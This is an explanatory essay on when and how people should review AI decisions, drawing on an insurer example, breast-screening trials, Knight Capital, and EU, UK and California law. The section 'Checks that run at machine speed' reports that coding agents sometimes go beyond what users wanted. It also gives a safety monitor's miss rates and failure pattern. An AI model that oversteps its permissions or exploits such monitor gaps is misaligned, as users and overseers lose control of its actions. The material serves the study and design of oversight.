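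An August 2026 version of the paper estimates what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access. Sol alone is right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would send 13.9% of the statements to people, who would add 0.4 percentage points to accuracy. For GPT-4o, the figures are 45.5% and 2.3 points. If people made every decision with Sol's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The researchers didn't run a new experiment, and assumed that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. They also looked at 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes and found that the database was wrong or ambiguous in 12, so Sol's true accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%.

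The experiment counted all errors as equally bad, so the AI could judge a statement alone with only 70% confidence. The insurer needs a much higher cut-off because a missed error costs so much. Reviewing its doubtful claims is worthwhile even though the AI gets about 97% of them right.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence from real work is the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard or AI-supported breast screening in 2021 and 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, software marked suspicious areas on the images and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1–9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. About 90% of these mammograms went to a single reader, according to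 *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening in the AI-supported group needed 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the final interval cancer results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

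| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did, since the confidence interval allowed for an increase of up to 18%.

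The trial shows that a screening programme can move radiologists' time from low-risk to high-risk mammograms without missing more cancers. It can't separate the benefit of this shift from the benefit of the marks on the images. At least one radiologist still read each mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that cases the AI classifies with high confidence can go unread.

In a Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, no radiologist read the mammograms that the AI rated low-risk, about two-thirds of the total, according to Allegretto in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The summary on cancer.fr (2026) reports that screening found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, up from 6.3. But radiologists also recalled about 15% more women for further tests, and the trial could not show that this increase was within its preset limit.

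### Why some confident decisions still need checking

We can count the six confident errors in the insurer's example only because the example is invented. A real insurer that never checked confident claims would not know whether they contained six errors or 600.

*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* shows that such errors occur. It covers 99,489 screening examinations in Norway. If no radiologist had read those with AI scores of 1–5, reading would have fallen by 55%, but the programme would have missed 15 of the 688 cancers that radiologists had found, or about one for every 3,700 unread examinations.

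The AI's confidence can also become less reliable over time or in a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers had to reset the threshold of Google's mammography system when they ran it at 12 sites in the UK's National Health Service, because the new data differed too much from the old. The insurer could have the same problem after changing its policies. If the AI applies last year's terms with high confidence, none of the affected claims will go to a person.

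Random checks catch very few individual errors. If the insurer's reviewers check 100 of the 9,500 confident claims each day, the sample will contain one of the six daily errors about once every 16 days. But suppose a fault suddenly makes 3% of the confident claims wrong. The chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one of the new errors is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰,

or about 95%. If the reviewers recognise 80% of the errors they see, they have a 91% chance of finding one on the first day.

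The extra claims would reduce the review time for each claim from 4.8 minutes to four. Mixing them unlabelled with the doubtful ones would probably help, since reviewers who know a claim comes from the confident group will expect it to be right. Showing that the confident claims have a very low error rate takes a much larger audit.

### Checks that run at machine speed

Selective review still takes minutes per case, which is too slow for an agent that acts every few seconds. Software can check such actions before they take effect. The simplest checks follow a fixed rule. For example, a program that compares the treatment date with the policy's dates will catch the insurer's out-of-date terms every time, if somebody has thought to write the rule.

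Other checks need judgement, so developers use a second AI model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check for the company's programming agent. Actions that only read information skip it, and so do edits to files in the user's project, because the user can review those later. Other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go through two stages:

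1. A fast filter answers yes or no to whether it should block the action. Anthropic tells it to block when in doubt.
2. If the filter flags the action, the model considers it again and reasons step by step before deciding.

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for both stages. It measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, and misses on 52 real actions where the agent went beyond what the user wanted.

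| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

In 10,000 harmless actions, the second stage cuts the number of false alarms from 850 to 40, but the check misses more of the real problems. The second stage raises the criterion and also makes the check better at telling real problems from harmless actions. The d′ calculated from these figures is about 2.9 for the filter alone and 3.6 for both stages. With only 52 test cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

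In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. This suggests using software to work out what a command will do and asking the user whether they wanted it, since they know that best.

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic considers the check a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all approvals, but arguably worse for anyone who reads each request carefully. It warns that the check is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". That advice seems right if the review really is careful, but in the company's August test of human approval, most people approved a clearly dangerous command.

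### When two checks miss the same errors

A company might add a human reviewer to an automated check and expect each to catch what the other misses. The share of errors that get past both is

the first check's miss rate × the share of those misses that the second check also misses.

Suppose the reviewer misses 40% of errors and the automated check misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, 40% × 20%, or 8%, of errors get past both. If the reviewer also misses everything the automated check misses, 20% get through, and the reviewer adds nothing to the automated check. Of the insurer's 20 daily errors, fewer than two would get through in the first case and four in the second.

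People and software often have the same blind spots because they rely on the same evidence. A claims reviewer and an automated check will both miss an out-of-date policy if neither can see its dates. Breast screening may have a similar problem. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the newer AI system gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but only 44.5% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. This gap doesn't prove that the AI and radiologists share a blind spot, because some interval cancers are too small to see at screening.

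Shared evidence can also make people overconfident. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who treats the AI's advice as independent when both rely partly on the same facts. The person in effect counts those facts twice, and can make worse decisions with informative advice than without it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found this mistake in the radiologists they studied. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggested training AI to focus on information that people are not already looking at.

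Combining people and AI works better when their mistakes differ. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because the people and the models made different errors that cancelled out. The study combined separate diagnoses, which differs from asking one person to approve an AI's answer.

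A company can measure how often its own two checks miss the same errors by putting the same 100 seeded errors through both. With the miss rates above, about eight errors will get past both checks if their misses are unrelated, and about 20 if they tend to miss the same ones.

### Limiting the damage from errors nobody notices

Some safeguards reduce harm even when no person or program recognises the error in time. The trading firm Knight Capital lacked a crucial one on 1 August 2012, when it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

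In a 2013 order against the firm, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explained what happened. A technician had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function, which the new orders accidentally switched on. That function kept sending trades because it had no working check for whether customers' orders had already been filled. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made things worse.

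Knight's system was ordinary software, not AI, but a better reviewer would also have struggled to keep up with it. An automatic halt could have worked. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected it to anything that could stop the trading. The firm built up unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, at an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a working limit would have stopped the trading in about a second.

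An automatic halt needs a threshold, and setting one means trading misses against false alarms, as with any other check. Suppose the insurer averages six complaints a day about wrong decisions, and its AI stops automatically on any day with 15 or more. If complaints arrive independently, a false halt will occur about once every two years. A fault that triples complaints has a 79% chance of triggering the halt on any given day. A fault that only doubles them has a 23% chance, so the halt will take about four days on average. Automatic halts are therefore better at catching sudden, large failures than subtle ones.

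Anthropic's coding agent stops and hands over to the user after an automated check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is available, it shuts down.

Limited permissions prevent some errors from doing harm. An agent that can read a customer database but not change it cannot delete a record by mistake. The insurer could likewise let its AI pay claims only up to a fixed amount. The AI could still handle most claims if most are small, but the insurer would also need to cap the day's total, or thousands of small errors could add up.

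Delays give people and slower checks time to work. If the insurer holds each payment for a day, it can compare the day's total with a normal day's and may notice a pattern that no single claim would reveal. But a delay can do harm if it holds back a safety action, as Uber's one-second delay held back the brakes.

Releasing an update gradually limits how many decisions a new fault can affect. If an insurer's updated AI would get 300 claims a day wrong, trying it on 5% of claims first reduces that to about 15. The insurer still has to look for errors during the week-long trial, or it will then release the same fault to everyone.

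Reversible actions let a company repair a mistake after someone finds it, but undoing an agent's work is harder than restoring a saved copy. Wang and colleagues found that in 56 of the 95 failed runs they examined, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again after a restore. They also cite research showing that a restored agent can repeat actions, including payments. A sent email or a payment to a closed account may be impossible to take back, so it makes sense to reserve human approval for such actions.

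## What does the law require of the reviewer, and who is blamed for a miss?

The law may require a human reviewer even where a company has decided that review isn't worth the money. The main rules in Europe and one in California differ in how competent the reviewer must be. None of them sets a minimum time for each decision or requires evidence that the reviewer catches errors.

### The EU AI Act

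The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires a design that lets a reviewer understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a safe stop. The design must also enable the reviewer "to remain aware" of automation bias.

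Awareness may not help much, since flawed advice seems to have misled even the physicians in Pakistan who had trained in evaluating AI output. A stop button is also of little use if the harmful action is over in a second.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or rights, and keep its logs for at least six months. The logs won't reveal missed errors, though.

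Neither article specifies how many decisions one person may review in an hour, or what share of errors that person should catch. A court could decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, or that oversight isn't effective if reviewers miss most errors. The Commission must also publish guidelines on both articles, which could settle some of these questions. For now, companies seem to be setting themselves a low standard. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it proves oversight.

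The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. The second check adds little if both people misread the same blurred photograph in the same way.

Companies don't have to comply with any of this yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August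 2030. A private employer could keep using an unchanged hiring system launched in November 2027 without ever meeting these duties.

### When does a person's involvement count?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The person can then ask for human intervention and contest the result.

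An organisation can avoid these limits by involving a person, but the ICO said in a 2019 post that reviewers need the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) also records the regulator's warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

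The second condition is essential, because even a careful reviewer will routinely agree with an AI that is nearly always right.

The leading case is the EU Court of Justice (CJEU)'s *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it outlined its methods but kept the weightings secret, and said its clients made the actual decisions.

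A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU ruled that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. If it were not, SCHUFA would not owe the woman an explanation, and the lender usually could not give one.

So Article 22 can still apply to the score even if a bank employee signs each refusal. But the judges did not examine how carefully bank staff read applications, or say how often staff would have to depart from the score for Article 22 not to apply. Their test also covers sensible reliance, since a lender with a very accurate score has good reason to follow it nearly every time.

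UK law is now more permissive. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions took full effect in February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may generally make such decisions, with tighter limits when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

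The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is draft guidance on these rules. According to *Automated decision making*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the reviewer must see the decision while it can still be changed, be able to change it, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the relevant data.

Many employers seem to fall short of this. The ICO examined automated recruitment tools at more than 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most believed the tools only supported managers' decisions, but the evidence suggested that the tools were making the decisions in practice. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives the example of a manager who studies candidates marked green but only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely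 automated.

The US campaign group EPIC objects that the UK rules leave a loophole if a person can press a button while software makes the real decision. An investigation applying the ICO's test would catch this. But organisations initially classify their own decisions, and the recruitment findings suggest they often misclassify them.

If the insurer's reviewers read only the 500 most doubtful claims, the other 9,500 decisions count as solely automated under the UK rules, and auditing a sample afterwards doesn't change that. The insurer can still review selectively if it offers the required safeguards wherever a decision significantly affects a customer. Having reviewers glance at every claim for 14 seconds instead would probably not count as meaningful human involvement.

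For the UK's intelligence services, a decision counts as automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision therefore doesn't count as automated if a reviewer had that opportunity, even if they didn't use it.

California has a more specific rule for health insurance. Since January 2025, its Physicians Make Decisions Act has required that any decision to deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity be made by a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue. That person must consider the patient's clinical history and the treating doctor's recommendation. This addresses a weakness in Cigna's process, in which medical directors reportedly never saw patients' records. California also sets deadlines for these decisions, but it doesn't require reviewers to spend a minimum amount of time on them.

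| | Must a reviewer exist? | Must the reviewer be competent? | Must the reviewer have enough time? | Must anyone show that the reviewer catches errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Yes | Only if "support" includes time | Not explicitly |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not always, but people can ask for one | In guidance | Not stated | No |
| UK data protection law | Not always, but people can ask for one | In guidance | Not stated | No |
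| California, medical necessity denials | Yes | Yes | Not stated | No |

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted solely automated decisions, while others stressed human discretion or required "meaningful" human input. His argument runs as follows:

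1. The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes.
2. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't.
3. The promise of oversight nevertheless makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm.
4. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to stop it.

Green concludes that such rules can be worse than useless, because they make flawed systems look legitimate without protecting anyone from them. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of the insurance broker Marsh share part of this worry. They wrote in an opinion piece for the IAPP that requiring a human in the loop can create a false sense of security and even increase the risks.

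The second step is too strong as a general claim, since reviewers in some experiments caught most of the errors. But the argument works even if the step is only sometimes true, because an agency can't know whether its reviewers are good if nobody has measured what they catch. The third step is harder to test, because that requires knowing which systems agencies would have rejected if they couldn't promise oversight. Utah relied on physicians' review to defend the Doctronic pilot, which is at least an example of the reasoning Green has in mind, though the program may well have been safe anyway.

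Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

The insurer could get the evidence from seeded errors, but it would have to keep testing after launch as new kinds of error were discovered. Green's proposal is about governments, and a private insurer has no equivalent of democratic approval, though a regulator could require the same evidence.

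### What a named person can still provide

The main reply to Green is that catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price list several other roles, including protecting people's dignity, justifying decisions and taking responsibility for them.

The woman in the SCHUFA case believed that some of the agency's data about her was wrong. A reviewer who could open her file, listen to her and correct the data might have helped her, even if that reviewer was poor at finding rare errors. Even if the refusal had stood, she might reasonably have felt better treated if someone had considered her circumstances and given her reasons.

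This is a good argument for giving people someone to appeal to, but a weaker one for having a person approve every decision in advance. A reviewer who spends a few seconds on each refusal doesn't listen to anyone, and may not be able to explain the result. Appeals also help only those who make them, and Cigna expected few of its patients to appeal. An organisation could keep a well-informed person for appeals without counting that person as protection against errors nobody reports.

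Making a named official responsible is useful if the official can change the system or refuse to use it. Otherwise, the official may only be there to take the blame.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes cases where the person nearest to an automated system is blamed for its failure despite having had limited control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, at the person's expense.

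One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which many people blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators made mistakes, but equipment that other people had designed had given them misleading information.

In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the AI governance lawyer Nanda Min Htin describes a similar trap for social workers who use predictive algorithms. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the algorithm and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

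Htin also counts the Uber safety driver in Tempe as an example. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge in 2023, while Uber settled a civil claim with the victim's family. She is less sympathetic than the operators at Three Mile Island because she was watching television instead of the road. But her carelessness doesn't excuse Uber's decisions about emergency braking and crew size.

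The AI Act places its oversight duties on developers and deployers, not on reviewers personally. This gives reviewers some protection, but what they did can still matter after an accident. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that people will ask how closely the reviewer followed the developer's oversight instructions. A reviewer may be unable to follow instructions that take three minutes if their employer allows 14 seconds per claim.

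### What counts as negligent oversight?

Negligence law asks whether someone took reasonable care. American courts often use a formula named after the judge Learned Hand, under which it is negligent to skip a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm and *L* the size of the loss. But a reviewer prevents only some of the harm, so the right-hand side should be multiplied by the hit rate. Suppose a careful check of a claim costs $2.50, 0.2% of claims are wrong and each wrong decision does $6,000 of harm. With a hit rate of 80%, a check prevents $9.60 of harm on average, so skipping it looks negligent. With a hit rate of 20%, it prevents only $2.40, and skipping it looks reasonable.

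The worse reviewers are at finding errors, the easier it is for a company to argue that it didn't need reviewers. Htin argues that when medical AI detects patterns doctors can't see, it makes little sense to call a doctor careless for failing to verify the result, because no amount of effort would make that possible.

Htin would therefore move much of the responsibility to the companies. Deployers would have to design the reviewer's job around what people can do, and train reviewers on how the system fails. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust enough for people to oversee. Both would have to monitor the system after release and report serious failures. If an AI caused harm that nobody could explain, a court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer could prove it had followed a recognised risk-management process.

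Htin's general direction seems right, because companies can often prevent an error much more cheaply than a reviewer can catch it. The insurer could add each policy's dates to the screen once, instead of paying people to look them up 10,000 times a day. But some of the duties he proposes go beyond the evidence. He would call it a breach to use an opaque system for high-stakes decisions without aids such as confidence scores and maps of the data behind an output, yet experiments on such aids have had mixed results. A developer could also follow every step of a recognised process and still sell a system whose errors no reviewer can see.

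Strict liability would avoid much of the argument about what a reasonable reviewer should have noticed. The company would pay for harm from a defective system even if no one had been careless, so it would have a direct interest in letting fewer errors through. Htin prefers negligence because he thinks strict liability would discourage innovation and threaten open-source development.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make it easier for some victims to prove their case, but only for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a system's complexity makes it excessively difficult for a victim to prove that it was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court must presume what the victim can't prove, provided the victim shows it is likely. The directive covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it won't help someone whose only loss is a refused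 loan.

Companies may also have a legal reason not to test their reviewers. If an insurer finds that its reviewers catch 20% of errors, a customer's lawyer can use that figure against it. An insurer can avoid creating this evidence by never testing. Courts could remove this advantage by treating the failure to test as negligent in itself. At 10,000 decisions a day, planting a few errors to test reviewers would cost little compared with the harm the results could help prevent.
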